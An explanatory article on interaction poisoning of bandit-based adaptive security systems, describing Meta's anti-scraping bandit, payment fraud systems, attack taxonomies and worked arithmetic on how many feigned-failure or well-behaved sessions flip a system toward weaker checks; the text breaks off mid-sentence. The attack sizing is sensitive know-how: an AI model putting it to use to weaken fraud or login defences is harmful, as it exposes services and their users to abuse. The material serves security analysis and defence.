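# Data Poisoning Through User Interaction in Bandit-Based Adaptive Security Systems

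## How a security system learns which check to apply

When a user logs in, makes a payment or requests data, an online service can let the session through, ask the user to prove something, or refuse. An adaptive security system decides using a policy that it keeps revising from the outcomes of earlier sessions. Some operators build this policy with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several actions, sees the result of that action only, and learns which action works best. Its training data is what users do after each check, so someone taking part as an ordinary user can deliberately behave misleadingly to push the system towards weaker checks. This is called interaction poisoning, and it requires no break-in. How far it can go depends on how the system scores outcomes and how it uses past scores to choose its next action.

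### From risk score to response

Wilson, Goh and colleagues (2025) observe in *Predictive Response Optimization* that almost every website with a login page blocks some attempts, lets some through and sends the rest to an additional check. That check may be a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs) or a code sent by text message. Traditionally, a classifier gives each attempt a suspicion score, and the site acts on scores above a threshold. The operator can adjust only that threshold, and raising it admits more abuse while lowering it inconveniences more legitimate users. Adding a separate response for middling scores gives the operator a second threshold, but both still depend only on how suspicious an attempt looks.

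How suspicious a login looks does not determine which check will work. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured fourteen of Google's login challenges against more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. Challenges that rely on something the user knows stopped as few as 10% of the attempts that began with phishing and 73% of the automated ones. Challenges that rely on the user's device stopped over 94% of the phishing attempts and 100% of the automated ones. A phisher and a bot with the same suspicion score therefore need different treatment. The checks also hinder legitimate users. In a sample of 1.2 million, 52% failed to sign in at first, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time.

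Payments raise the same problem. The main extra check is 3D Secure, a protocol that can require the cardholder to confirm a purchase, for example with a one-time code. *Optimizing payments at scale*, by the payment processor Stripe, notes that customers of many US banks often fail to complete this step, so challenging them loses sales and may not reduce fraud. *3DS rule experimentation and optimization* (2023), by the food-delivery company Deliveroo, reports that the company could eliminate almost all payment fraud by challenging every customer, but its orders and profit would drop considerably.

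An operator can write finer rules, as Deliveroo did. In late 2022 its staff tested the busiest ones by exempting a group of users from each rule and comparing the extra profit and saved fees with the extra fraud losses. Many rules cost more than they saved. Removing or loosening them cut the share of orders sent to 3D Secure by nearly 40%, and the company reported no additional fraud risk. But such a test describes only the period in which it ran, and fraudsters change their methods. *Optimizing payment conversion rates with contextual multi-armed bandits* (van Rooijen, 2020) reports that the payment processor Adyen, which had also relied on such tests, had to rerun them whenever conditions changed, and that each additional feature that split the traffic left groups too small to compare.

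The operator also cannot simply train a classifier to choose the best response. A classifier needs past sessions labeled with the best response, and nobody knows those labels. Finding them would require running the same session once under each response.

### Context, action, reward and regret

A bandit algorithm can learn without being given the right answers. The name comes from a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines to play, without knowing their payouts and while paying for every pull. *Contextual Bandits in Payment Processing* (Vangara and Egg, 2025) describes the process as a loop. In round $t$, the algorithm receives a context $x_t$, which is everything the system knows about the session before it chooses, including account age, device, amount and scores from other classifiers. It picks an action $a_t$, here one of the available security responses, and then receives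 a reward $r_t(a_t)$, a number that scores the outcome. In a security system, the reward has to combine abuse prevented with inconvenience avoided, because rewarding only safety would favour blocking everyone and rewarding only convenience would favour checking no one.

Regret measures how well the algorithm does. It is the reward lost by not always having chosen the best action. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (2018) has a formal definition in terms of losses. In terms of rewards it reads

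$$R_T=\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(\pi^*(x_t))-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(a_t),$$

where $T$ is the number of sessions and $\pi^*$ is the policy, out of all those the designer is willing to consider, with the highest expected reward. Regret is a yardstick for theory. An operator cannot read it off the logs, because the logs do not contain the rewards that $\pi^*$ would have earned.

The system records only the result of the action it chose, and this is the most important feature of the formulation. If it blocks a login, it does not learn whether the real owner was trying to log in. If it demands a one-time code and the user supplies it, it does not learn whether a CAPTCHA would have worked as well. Its estimate for each response comes only from the sessions that received that response, so whoever was behind those sessions supplied the data for that estimate.

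An algorithm that always takes the action with the best record can get stuck. Suppose a strict check happens to do badly in its first few sessions. The algorithm stops choosing it, so no new results arrive and the bad record never changes. Bandit algorithms avoid this by exploration, which means occasionally choosing an action that does not currently look best in order to learn about it. Exploration has a downside in any setting, and in security it is that some risky sessions get a check that the system rates as inferior.

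### Three rules for choosing

Three rules for mixing exploration with using what the algorithm already knows recur in the literature and in running systems. They are easiest to follow if we first consider an algorithm that doesn't use context. $N_i$ is the number of sessions so far that received action $i$, and $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward in those sessions. Suppose a strict check has an average reward of 0.70 over 900 sessions, a light check has 0.60 over 100 sessions, and the noise in a single reward has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.3.

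The simplest rule is epsilon-greedy. In the form that Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, use, the algorithm tries each of the $K$ actions once and after that follows

$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{a uniformly random action} & \text{with probability } \epsilon_t\\ \arg\max_i \hat\mu_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\epsilon_t$ at 0.1, the next session in the example gets the strict check with probability 0.95 and the light check with probability 0.05, because the system chooses at random 10% of the time and half of those choices are the strict check. The rule does not account for how much evidence lies behind each average. If the designer holds $\epsilon_t$ constant, regret grows in proportion to the number of sessions, because a fixed share of them gets a random check. Designers commonly address this by shrinking $\epsilon_t$ like $1/t$. Epsilon-greedy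 remains popular in industry because it works with any prediction model.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, has no random element. It adds to each average a bonus for uncertainty and takes the highest total:

$$a_t=\arg\max_i\left\{\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}\right\}.$$

The bonus shrinks as an action collects sessions and grows very slowly with time, so the algorithm eventually retries an action it has neglected. In the example, the strict check scores about $0.70+0.08=0.78$ and the light check about $0.60+0.24=0.84$. UCB therefore picks the light check despite its lower average, because after only 100 sessions its true average could be higher than 0.60. If the light check keeps averaging 0.60, its score falls below the strict check's after about 75 more sessions, and the algorithm switches back.

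Thompson sampling, after the statistician William R. Thompson, who published the idea in 1933, turns uncertainty into chance. For each action the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the action's true average reward. It draws one value from each distribution and takes the action with the highest draw:

$$\tilde\mu_i\sim\mathcal N\!\left(\hat\mu_i,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{N_i}\right),\qquad a_t=\arg\max_i\tilde\mu_i.$$

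This version of Thompson sampling assumes normally distributed rewards and no prior information about the averages. In the example, it would choose the light check in fewer than one session in a thousand. If the light check's average of 0.60 came from ten sessions instead of a hundred, it would be chosen about 15% of the time. The same record therefore leads to three different choices: a light check for one session in twenty under epsilon-greedy, for the next session under UCB, and almost never under Thompson sampling.

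Real systems replace the plain averages with a model that predicts the reward from the context. The best-known version for UCB is LinUCB, which fits a linear model for each action $a$ and scores the action as

$$x^\top\theta_a+\alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1}x}.$$

Here $x$ is the list of context features, $\theta_a$ holds the weight of each feature for action $a$, and $A_a$ summarizes the contexts in which the system has already tried that action. The first term is the prediction. The second is the uncertainty bonus, which is scaled by $\alpha$ and is large for sessions unlike any that received the action before. All users share the same weights for each action. This lets the system make predictions for a new account, but it also means that the outcome of one person's session changes the predictions for other people's sessions with similar features.

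### Meta's Predictive Response Optimization

The most fully documented security system of this kind is Predictive Response Optimization, which Wilson and colleagues built at Meta and described in February 2025. It defends Instagram and Facebook against scraping, the automated collection of user data. They treat the choice of response as a contextual bandit problem, and in controlled experiments the system stopped more scraping on both networks than hand-written rules did.

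The list of responses runs from nothing to the loss of the account for a time. On both networks the system could:

- take no action;
- end only the session that looks automated;
- end all of the account's sessions, so that the user has to log in again;
- end all sessions and allow only one at a time from then on;
- send the account through the recovery procedure for hijacked accounts;
- disable the account temporarily.

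On Instagram, the bandit could also show a warning the user must acknowledge, send a one-time code by text message, or show a CAPTCHA. Other classifiers still screen accounts before the bandit. In the experiments, it handled only accounts that at least one automation classifier had flagged, at a threshold where 90% of the flags were correct.

The context consists of features of the account and its traffic, such as the account's age, number of sessions, frequency of requests, earlier responses to the account, and the number of accounts on the same internet address. The Instagram model used 201 such features and the Facebook model used 15.

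For the reward, the engineers picked metrics of abuse and metrics of cost, measured each over a fixed period after the response, and added them up with weights:

$$r(x,a)=-\sum_{j} w_j\, m_j(x,a).$$

The minus sign is there because every metric $m_j$ counts something bad. The weights put different metrics on one scale. In an example from Wilson and colleagues, one metric counts spam posts and another counts legitimate posts that the system blocks by mistake. Weighting the second five times as heavily would mean that blocking one legitimate post is as bad as letting five spam posts through. A separate controller resets the weights to keep the costs within budget. This requires no retraining, since the system applies the weights only after making its predictions.

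The scraping application used three metrics. The abuse metric counts requests that match known scraping patterns and gives more weight to requests that return more personal information. Security analysts write the patterns, with some automated expansion. For example, a pattern might match a particular scripting tool calling a particular address. Scraping that matches no pattern therefore counts as harmless use in the reward. The other two metrics measure inconvenience to users. One is the number of days on which the account is active, which falls if a response drives the user away. The other is the number of days on which the user files a bug report, on the theory that people who are wrongly checked mistake the check for a malfunction. Fewer than three users in a thousand filed a report, and the models predicted this metric poorly. On Instagram, their error was slightly larger than if they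 had predicted zero for everyone. Most of what the system learns about inconvenience must therefore come from whether people keep using the product.

The engineers train a separate regression model for each pair of metric and response. Two metrics and three responses make six models in the spam example; the three metrics and nine responses on Instagram make 27. The model for a given pair learns only from accounts that received that response. If $X$ is the table of their features and $Y$ the list of their later values on the metric, the model is

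$$\Sigma=(X^\top X+\lambda I)^{-1},\qquad \theta=\Sigma X^\top Y.$$

This is ridge regression, a linear fit with a term $\lambda$ that keeps the weights small when data are scarce. For a new account with features $x$, it gives a prediction, $x^\top\theta$, and an uncertainty, the variance $\nu\, x^\top\Sigma x$, which is larger where there is little past data on the response. The engineers control exploration with the constant $\nu$, which they set to 0.05.

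When an account comes up for a decision, the system uses the weights $w_j$ to combine the predictions for each response, and their variances, into a bell curve for that response's total reward. As in Thompson sampling, it then draws one value from each curve and applies the response with the highest draw. The design ignores any effect that a response to one account has on the metrics of others, so that the system can decide on each account separately and quickly.

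The system retrains its model every day on a sample of past decisions. The amount of data in the sample falls exponentially with age, so recent behaviour dominates, though a fraction of older records remains. Wilson and colleagues explain that the model has to keep up with constant changes in abusers' tactics and business needs.

The bandit learns from the results of its own decisions, so it has no data of its own when it is first deployed. Meta's engineers started it with logs from the rules it was to replace, which recorded each account's features and what happened after the rule acted. A typical Instagram rule simply disabled an account if its highest automation score passed a threshold, and otherwise did nothing. Logs from such a rule contain no evidence about CAPTCHAs or warnings, so the system has to gather it by exploring. The formulas above already produce this exploration, because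 a response with few records has a wide curve and so wins some of the draws. The system had been retraining daily for two to four weeks when the experiments began.

### Other uses in payments and login

Wilson and colleagues knew of no earlier work in any branch of security that used machine learning to choose from a list of enforcement responses. Several systems are similar, but they differ in whether they use a bandit algorithm and in which outcomes earn a reward.

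Stripe describes its choice of fraud intervention as a contextual bandit. For each possible intervention, such as a CAPTCHA or a 3D Secure challenge, its models estimate how the intervention would change the chance of a completed sale, the chance of fraud and the cost. The system then chooses the one with the highest expected profit. Stripe does not explain how the system explores.

Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, uses a close relative of LinUCB to decide which restrictions to place on merchants. Liu, Lu and colleagues describe the system in *Adaptive Merchant-Centric Risk Control via Unbiased Decision-Making and Dynamic Optimization in E-Commerce*. It estimates the probability of a risk incident and the probability of a complaint for every merchant and restriction. It updates these estimates as LinUCB does, but explores by applying random restrictions to a share of merchants, 30%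 in the evaluation. Results take from several days to a month to arrive. Early on, the system leaned towards lenient restrictions, although no attacker was involved. The engineers found that the random sample contained too many lenient ones, which made the model overconfident in them, and corrected this by temporarily applying random restrictions to more merchants.

Adyen's system is also a contextual bandit, but its aim is sales, not security. One option van Rooijen lists is whether to require 3D Secure, but the reward is 1 if the payment succeeds and 0 if it fails, so fraud discovered later does not count against a choice. The system retrained weekly and explored on a fixed share of payments. In the later version that Vangara and Egg tested, payments reach the bandit only after passing separate risk checks. They compared epsilon-greedy with SquareCB, which is less likely to choose an option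 the further its predicted reward falls below the best.

A contextual bandit can also choose which card transactions human experts examine. *A Survey on Practical Applications of Multi-Armed and Contextual Bandits* (Bouneffouf and Rish, 2019) describes a 2018 example by Soemers and colleagues, in which the bandit selects some transactions to improve the model, so that it can follow changes in fraudsters' behaviour.

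Two of the documented cases use methods related to bandits. Deliveroo ran controlled tests of fixed rules, and people made the changes afterwards. When a Facebook user mistypes a password, the service either sends a one-time code or asks the user to try again. Apostolopoulos (2021), in *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, treats this choice as reinforcement learning, which, unlike a bandit, values whole sequences of choices. The difference is small in practice, since 80% of the sequences had a single step. Facebook trained the first model on three weeks of data in which the service chose between the two responses at random. It then let the model choose, with 10% random exploration to gather data for retraining. The reward was a weighted difference between user activity and the cost of sending codes, with no term for account theft. The paper lists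 the lack of adversarial behaviour in the typical case as one reason the problem is easier to learn from logs.

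## What poisoning through use is, and how it differs from an exploit

Unlike Facebook's password prompt, a system that chooses checks for suspected scrapers or card thieves needs to account for adversaries, because some of the people who generate its training data would benefit if it learned to choose the wrong checks.

### An exact definition

An attack counts as interaction poisoning if it meets three conditions:

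1. The attacker controls only their own sessions. They can open accounts, decide how those accounts behave and decide how to respond to a check. They cannot choose the check, and they cannot alter the records of anyone else's sessions.
2. Every input is valid. The service would accept each request from any user, and it processes the request as its designers intended.
3. The attacker behaves this way in order to change how the system treats later sessions, whether their own or other people's.

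One attacker may control thousands of accounts, and all of them count as the attacker's own. Wilson and colleagues name fake accounts and compromised accounts among the usual means of abuse on social networks. Using an account with a stolen password still counts as poisoning through use, because the attacker has broken into the account but not into the learning system. An example in *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (Ma and Zhou, 2023) falls just outside this category. A seller cannot control what customers prefer, but can give them coupons so that they respond better to the seller's product. The feedback shifts as the seller wished, but it comes from customers acting for their own reasons.

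Whether an input is valid depends on its form, not on the user's motive. A login with the right password, a failed CAPTCHA and a complaint sent through the help page are all valid, but a malformed request that crashes the server is not.

The attacker's aim can also be put in symbols. Let $\pi_s(a\mid x)$ be the probability that the system responds with action $a$ to a session with context $x$ at some later time $s$, and let $\pi^0_s(a\mid x)$ be what that probability would have been if the attacker had stayed away. The attacker has a target action $a^\dagger$, such as the light check, and tries to make

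$$\pi_s(a^\dagger\mid x)-\pi^0_s(a^\dagger\mid x)$$

large for the contexts in which they plan to commit abuse. The operator cannot calculate this difference from its logs, because it never ran the same system without the attacker.

This definition does not depend on regret, for a reason Ma and Zhou explain with an example. A recommender has two products that attract clicks equally well, and the seller of one wants it shown every time. If the seller succeeds, regret stays at zero because the two products are equally good. The same can happen with security checks. Suppose a CAPTCHA and a texted code earn equal rewards, and the attacker owns software that solves the CAPTCHA. If the attacker pushes the system to choose the CAPTCHA in every session, the system's measured regret stays at zero, at least until the abuse begins.

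*Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, pairs a taxonomy of attacks on online learning with a discussion of how each application limits an adversary. At a login page, one important limit is that the system chooses which check a user gets. This limit separates interaction poisoning from the most similar formal model, which Zeng, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*. Their attacker can add a limited number of fake records to the learner's history but cannot change the feedback of real users. Each fake record pairs an action with a reward inside the normal range, and the learner treats it like any other. These conditions match the definition of interaction poisoning, but Zeng and colleagues have review sites in mind, where a fake user can rate any restaurant, recommended or not. At a login page,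 someone who received a CAPTCHA cannot submit a result for a texted code. An attacker who wants to discredit the texted code must wait until the system sends one, so the model gives the attacker more freedom than a security system would.

### False feedback and true feedback

The learner sees a record of what followed each check, and an attacker can use that record in two ways.

An attacker may give false feedback, for example by deliberately failing a CAPTCHA they can read or by complaining that a code never arrived when it did. In Meta's system, bug reports and lost days of activity both count against a response. The operator of a group of scraping accounts could therefore report faults that do not exist, or leave accounts idle after a forced logout, as an annoyed customer might. The log would record the inactivity accurately, but the inactivity would not mean that anyone was annoyed. Honest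 users rarely file bug reports, so relatively few fake ones could outnumber the real ones.

The feedback may also be true. The attacker receives a light check and then does nothing wrong, so the system correctly records that no abuse followed. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with email. A spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends harmless messages with the same words in another order, such as "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two, so it correctly learns that the early messages are harmless and then lets the spam through. The attack works less well for messages with words that strongly indicate spam. The filter also has to retrain on the harmless messages before the campaign starts, which would be easy to arrange with a system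 that retrains every day, as Meta's does.

Attackers usually supply misleading but true feedback by behaving well, but they can also do it by behaving badly. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack by Newsome and others on Polygraph, a program that learns to recognise viruses. The attacker puts the same irrelevant feature into every virus that Polygraph trains on. Polygraph learns to treat the feature as a necessary part of the virus and misses later copies that lack it, even though it labelled every training sample correctly. A fraudster could similarly commit abuse only after passing the strict check, which would give that check a genuine record of failure.

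The difference matters for defence. If the operator investigates a complaint and finds that the code did arrive, it can throw the complaint out, but investigating a well-behaved session will only confirm that the session was well behaved. The mistake is to infer from that session how later ones will go. Many learning methods rest on what Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption, that future data will come from the same distribution as the training data. The well-behaved attacker makes this assumption false without falsifying any records. Verifying feedback therefore helps mainly against false feedback, while limiting which checks the learner may choose works against both attacks, because the limit does not depend on feedback.

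### Where the standard taxonomies place it

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, classified attacks on learning systems along three axes, and their 2010 paper developed the scheme. Influence, the most relevant axis here, separates causative attacks, which alter training through control over training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe the model or exploit its existing mistakes without changing training. A second axis separates attacks on integrity, which get harmful input accepted as harmless, from attacks on availability, which cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable, usually by blocking legitimate users. The third, specificity, ranges from attacks on a single case to attacks on any case that will do.

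Poisoning a system towards weaker checks is a causative integrity attack, and it can be as specific as the attacker likes. Poisoning can also push a system towards stricter checks, which is an attack on availability. Barreno and colleagues mention a merchant who wants a security system to block traffic to a competitor's shop. They also describe Chung and Mok's attack on Autograph, a program that writes rules for blocking computer worms. The attacker's machine first scans the network, which Autograph takes as a sign of infection. The machine then sends traffic that resembles legitimate requests to a chosen site, and Autograph learns a rule that blocks those requests.

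The 2006 paper briefly discusses online learning, in which a system keeps learning while it is in use. Online learners can follow long-term changes in their data, but an adversary can shape those changes, and gradual attacks may be hard to detect. A bandit algorithm is an online learner that also decides which data to collect next, so early manipulation can affect which checks it tests later.

The taxonomy does not fit bandits perfectly. Barreno and colleagues consider only systems that sort inputs into harmful and harmless, and they note that their analysis of errors is not straightforward to extend to more categories. A bandit that shows a hijacker a CAPTCHA when a texted code would have stopped them has chosen a worse response, but it has not classified the session as harmless. How much the worse response matters depends on the hijacker's tools.

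*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), the current taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, defines an integrity violation more broadly, as interference that makes a system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce the output the adversary wants. This covers a wrongly chosen check. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage at which they occur. Poisoning occurs in training, when the model learns from data, and evasion occurs in deployment, when the finished model handles new inputs. The taxonomy also lists what an attacker may control, including training data, test data, the model and its source code. An interaction poisoner controls some of the training data but not the model or its code.

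NIST's list also includes clean-label poisoning, in which the attacker supplies training examples but does not control their labels, the answers the model learns from. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of malware services, where anyone can submit a file but antivirus tools label it. In a bandit, the reward serves as the label. An attacker who feigns failure chooses a false reward, so the attack resembles ordinary poisoning with wrong labels, whereas one who behaves well leaves the reward correct, as in clean-label poisoning.

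Vassilev and colleagues say that poisoning is difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. The real cases they list all come from systems that kept updating on what people sent them: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. A bandit-based security system updates in the same way, so anyone with an account controls a small part of its training. NIST's distinction between the training and deployment stages is also less clear for such a system, because every session it handles in deployment can become training data. A single session can therefore be both an attempt at evasion and a contribution to the next version of the policy.

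### Exploits, evasion, interception and drift

Several other things can make a security system respond badly, and an operator who confuses them with interaction poisoning will choose the wrong remedy.

| | What someone does | Effect on the learned policy | When it pays off | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software exploit | Uses a flaw in the code | None needed | At once | Patch the flaw |
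| Evasion of a fixed model | Disguises a harmful session | None | In that session | Improve the model |
| Interception | Changes feedback on its way to the learner | Moves it | After the learner updates | Secure the connection, audit the data |
| Drift | Nothing aimed at the learner | Moves it, often rightly | Nobody planned a payoff | Retrain |
| Interaction poisoning | Uses the service validly to influence the learner | Moves it | After the learner updates | Limit the learner's choices, verify or discount feedback |

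Barreno and colleagues used "attack" for an action against a learning system and "intrusion" for an action against the computers it protects. Interaction poisoning is an attack in this sense and usually prepares for an intrusion, while an exploit typically goes straight to the intrusion. Exploits also tend to leave evidence, such as a request no ordinary customer would send, which an engineer can repeat to confirm the flaw. In a poisoned log, each record looks ordinary and only the pattern across many records is unusual.

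Some exploits use only valid inputs. If a shop's software accepts the same voucher twice, customers can profit without sending anything malformed. This exploit works on the first attempt and does not depend on the software learning anything, whereas interaction poisoning has no effect until the system updates.

Repair also differs, because a patch makes the next exploit attempt fail, whereas after poisoning there may be no faulty code to correct. The operator then has to find and remove the misleading records, or wait for them to lose influence. Because Meta's training sample favours recent data, a poisoner who stopped would lose most of their influence over time, but a new one could gain influence quickly.

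Evasion exploits a model's existing mistakes without changing the model, whereas poisoning changes the model so that it makes new ones. For example, Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages that sent about 4,600 images it was uncertain about to human analysts. Researchers found that attackers had altered 100 of them to fool the detector, mostly with simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring.

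Much of the theory on attacking bandits concerns interception. In Jun and colleagues' model, the attacker sees each reward before the learner does and can change it. They argue that large services choose actions, collect rewards and update policies in separate places, so an attacker could interfere where the parts connect. Rangi, Tran-Thanh and colleagues, in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, compare this to a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly alters messages between two parties, and discuss a secure channel and auditing as remedies. A secure channel would not stop interaction poisoning, because it would deliver a feigned failure to the learner unchanged.

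The literature often discusses the two threats together. Ma and Zhou motivate their work with fake reviews and click fraud, which malicious users commit, but the attacker in their formal model sits between the environment and the learner. Zeng and colleagues object that someone who wants to promote a restaurant cannot rewrite real customers' feedback in every round, and can at most register some fake customers. Results about such an attacker therefore apply to interaction poisoning only where a user can produce the same effect on the learner through their own sessions.

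Drift is hardest to distinguish from poisoning, because both reach the learner as a change in how users behave. Customers buy new phones, fraudsters adopt new tools, and the system is supposed to adapt. In industrial plants, operators often retrain attack detectors because normal sensor readings change over time. Vassilev and colleagues report that an attacker can imitate the readings of a corrupted sensor during retraining, so that the detector accepts them and later misses the real attack. An operator who makes a system adapt more slowly to its users protects it against poisoning but also delays its response to drift.

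### A weakness of design or a bug

Calling interaction poisoning a weakness of design, and not a bug, implies that no correction to the code will remove it. The argument has three premises:

1. The system must learn from its users, because their behaviour shows how well a check works and how much it inconveniences people.
2. Some users are hostile and would gain if the policy changed.
3. The system cannot distinguish a sincere response to a check from one that somebody staged to influence it.

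If all three are true, hostile users can move the policy while every component does what its designers specified.

"Must" is too strong in the first premise. Deliveroo's experiments with fixed rules also relied on customers' behaviour, but a person could question an odd result before acting on it, and an attacker would have had to be active during the test. However, hand-written rules do not adapt when adversaries learn to get past a response, which Wilson and colleagues count among their main failings. Barreno and colleagues described the same trade-off in 2006. Fixing more of the system in advance leaves an adversary less to manipulate, but the system can also learn less from legitimate data. The operator's exposure therefore depends on how much it chooses to learn from users.

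Poisoning may not be worth the effort for small-time criminals. Someone with a hundred stolen cards may prefer to use them today. Good behaviour takes time and accounts, and if it does weaken a check, every other thief whose sessions look similar benefits without doing any of the work. Poisoning makes more sense for a large group that produces most of the traffic of a particular kind, since it would keep most of the gain. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails around 2016 in attempts to train Gmail's filter to let later malicious ones through, so some have thought the effort worthwhile.

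Operators know more than the third premise seems to allow. Meta's engineers, for instance, knew that most of the accounts reaching the bandit were automated, but they could not tell from this why an automated account went quiet after a forced logout. Whoever ran the account may have given up, or may have wanted to make forced logouts look harmful. Rangi and colleagues raise a different objection, that the learner can recover its normal performance by verifying a limited number of rewards. In their model, a verified reward is the one the environment produced before anyone interfered with it. A fraudster who behaves well for a month produces a reward that is already genuine, so verification would not change it. The premise therefore holds best for true feedback, and for false feedback it depends on how much checking the system's operator does.

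One can also accept all three premises and reject the conclusion, on the grounds that an attacker succeeds only because the reward fails to measure what the operator cares about, and a badly chosen reward is a bug. After Meta's system showed signs of acting too harshly on the mobile website, the engineers added another user metric, and the loss of users fell by 68%. An operator worried about fraud could also correct a reward like Adyen's, which ignored fraud discovered later. Where a reward gives bad results even when everyone is honest, it makes sense to call it a bug and fix it.

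But fixing the reward does not remove the whole problem. Barreno and colleagues (2010) assume that the learner can obtain the true label of every training example, which is equivalent to having a perfect reward. The spammer with the reordered words still succeeds, because the attacker chooses which true examples the filter sees. The same applies to a security system that uses some people's sessions to decide how to treat others. Correcting the reward removes ways of cheating the measurement, but the system still learns from people who can choose how to behave.

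### Hard cases

Suppose a service introduces a new check and a third of its honest customers give up. The learner records the loss and moves to a lighter check. This is not interaction poisoning, because nobody was trying to change the policy, but an attacker who faked failures on the same scale could produce an identical log. Wilson and colleagues report a related case in which a bug changed how one response behaved, and the system automatically stopped selecting it. That was the right reaction, but an attacker who could imitate the symptoms of such a bug might provoke it too. Because the log doesn't record intent, an operator who suspects poisoning needs other evidence, such as signs that the same person runs the accounts that gave up.

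A boycott is a more awkward case. If customers agree to abandon every login that asks for a texted code, hoping that the service will drop the codes, they meet all three conditions of the definition. They use only their own accounts, every input is valid, and they want to change how the system treats later sessions. Yet what the system learns from them is accurate, since the codes really do drive customers away. It is therefore better not to assume that everyone who fits the definition is a criminal.

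Bots that learn to pass a check are normally evading it. When adversaries began to get past one of Meta's responses, the system selected that response less often, the opposite of what they would have wanted. But this depends on the system detecting the abuse. Meta's reward counts scraping that matches no known pattern as harmless use, so a check that such bots had beaten would appear to work very well, and the system might choose it more often. If the bots' operator didn't plan this, it is still evasion, with a side effect that helps the operator. It becomes interaction poisoning once the operator holds the bots back after they pass so that the check continues to look effective.

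The last case is a customer who spends a year making honest purchases and then commits fraud. The year changes the context, because the account is now old and has a record of successful payments. A fixed rule that trusts old accounts would be as vulnerable to this as a bandit. Suppose the operator had stopped all learning on the day the customer opened the account. If the fraud would still have received a light check, the customer evaded the policy and did not poison it. Now suppose the same person runs a thousand accounts, behaves well with all of them, and then commits fraud through new accounts that have no history. If the new accounts get a light check only because the system learned from the old ones, this is interaction poisoning.

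## How valid sessions shift the learned choice of check

An attacker's sessions can loosen a check only if they outweigh the results from everyone else's sessions. The number of sessions needed depends mostly on how far apart the checks are to begin with. The example below shows the arithmetic with invented round numbers, not taken from any product.

### When the ranking reverses

A service gives each session either a strict check or a light check and scores the result between 0 and 1. Honest sessions, meaning all those the attacker does not control, average 0.90 on the strict check and 0.80 on the light check, so the gap $D$ is 0.10. These averages already include some ordinary fraud. The attacker supplies a share $q$ of all sessions. These score 0 on the strict check, for example because the attacker claims that a code never arrived, and 1 on the light check, because the attacker passes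 it and then does nothing wrong. The system cannot tell which sessions are the attacker's, so they make up the same share $q$ of the results for both checks.

The light check overtakes the strict one when

$$(1-q)\times 0.80+q\times 1\;>\;(1-q)\times 0.90+q\times 0.$$

Collecting the honest terms gives $q>(1-q)D$, and therefore

$$q>\frac{D}{1+D}=\frac{0.10}{1.10}\approx 9.1\%.$$

For instance, when hostile sessions make up 10% of the total, the strict check averages 0.81 and the light check 0.82. The system now prefers the light check, although honest users behave exactly as before. To cause this switch, the attacker needs more than $D$ hostile sessions for every honest one, which here is more than one for every ten.

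An attacker who distorts only one of the two averages needs a larger share of sessions than one who distorts both. Suppose the hostile sessions fail the strict check but average the usual 0.80 on the light one. The ranking then reverses when $(1-q)\times 0.90$ falls below 0.80, which requires $q$ above 11.1%. If they instead score 1 on the light check and the usual 0.90 on the strict one, the light check's average must rise from 0.80 to above 0.90, which requires $q$ above 50%.

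The difference arises because a hostile session moves a check's average in proportion to the distance between the session's score and that average. A score of 0 is 0.90 below the strict check's average, while a score of 1 is only 0.20 above the light check's. Closing the 0.10 gap therefore takes a hostile share of 0.10/0.90 by lowering the strict check's average, or 0.10/0.20 by raising the light check's. Doing both combines the distances, so the share falls to 0.10/1.10, or 9.1%. If most sessions went badly and the strict and light checks averaged 0.20 and 0.10, the two one-sided shares would swap, and good behaviour on the light check would take a smaller share of hostile sessions than bad behaviour on the strict one.

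In this example, an attacker cannot shift the learned choice by behaving well on both checks. If every hostile session scores 1 whatever check it gets, the gap shrinks to $(1-q)D$ but never closes. The attacker has to lower the strict check's score, either by feigning failure or by committing real abuse after passing it.

These thresholds apply to the records the system currently learns from. An attacker who arrives after a year of honest traffic must also outweigh that year's records, unless the system has discarded them. Formal results on attack cost cover such cases. The shift also depends on the algorithm, since epsilon-greedy switches its preference as soon as one average passes the other, while Thompson sampling moves traffic gradually as the averages approach each other.

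### Small groups of users

The number of hostile sessions in a 9.1% share depends on how many honest sessions the context gets. Suppose the system learns separately for a narrow context with 200 honest sessions a day, such as new accounts in one country that use one old phone model. The attacker needs at least 21 hostile sessions a day, which leave the strict check at about 0.814 and the light check at about 0.819. In a context with a million honest sessions a day, the same attack takes 100,001 hostile sessions a day.

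One person with a few dozen accounts could supply 21 sessions a day, but 100,001 would require a large operation that would be much easier to notice. Detailed contexts are useful because checks work differently for different users, but each added detail leaves fewer honest sessions to dilute a hostile one. Models that share weights between contexts separate them less fully, so a hostile session's influence can spread to other groups.

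The gap between the checks matters as much as the size of the group. If the strict check led by only 0.02, five hostile sessions a day would be enough to change the learned choice against 200 honest ones. A system with many similar checks will have many such small gaps.

### Why the shift outlasts the attack

A bandit learns about a check only from sessions that receive it. Suppose that while the system was new and still splitting its traffic evenly, as Facebook's password prompt did for its first three weeks of data, the attacker supplied 20% of the sessions. The system collected 1,000 results for each check, and the strict check now averages 0.72 against 0.84 for the light one. The attacker then stops, and this happens:

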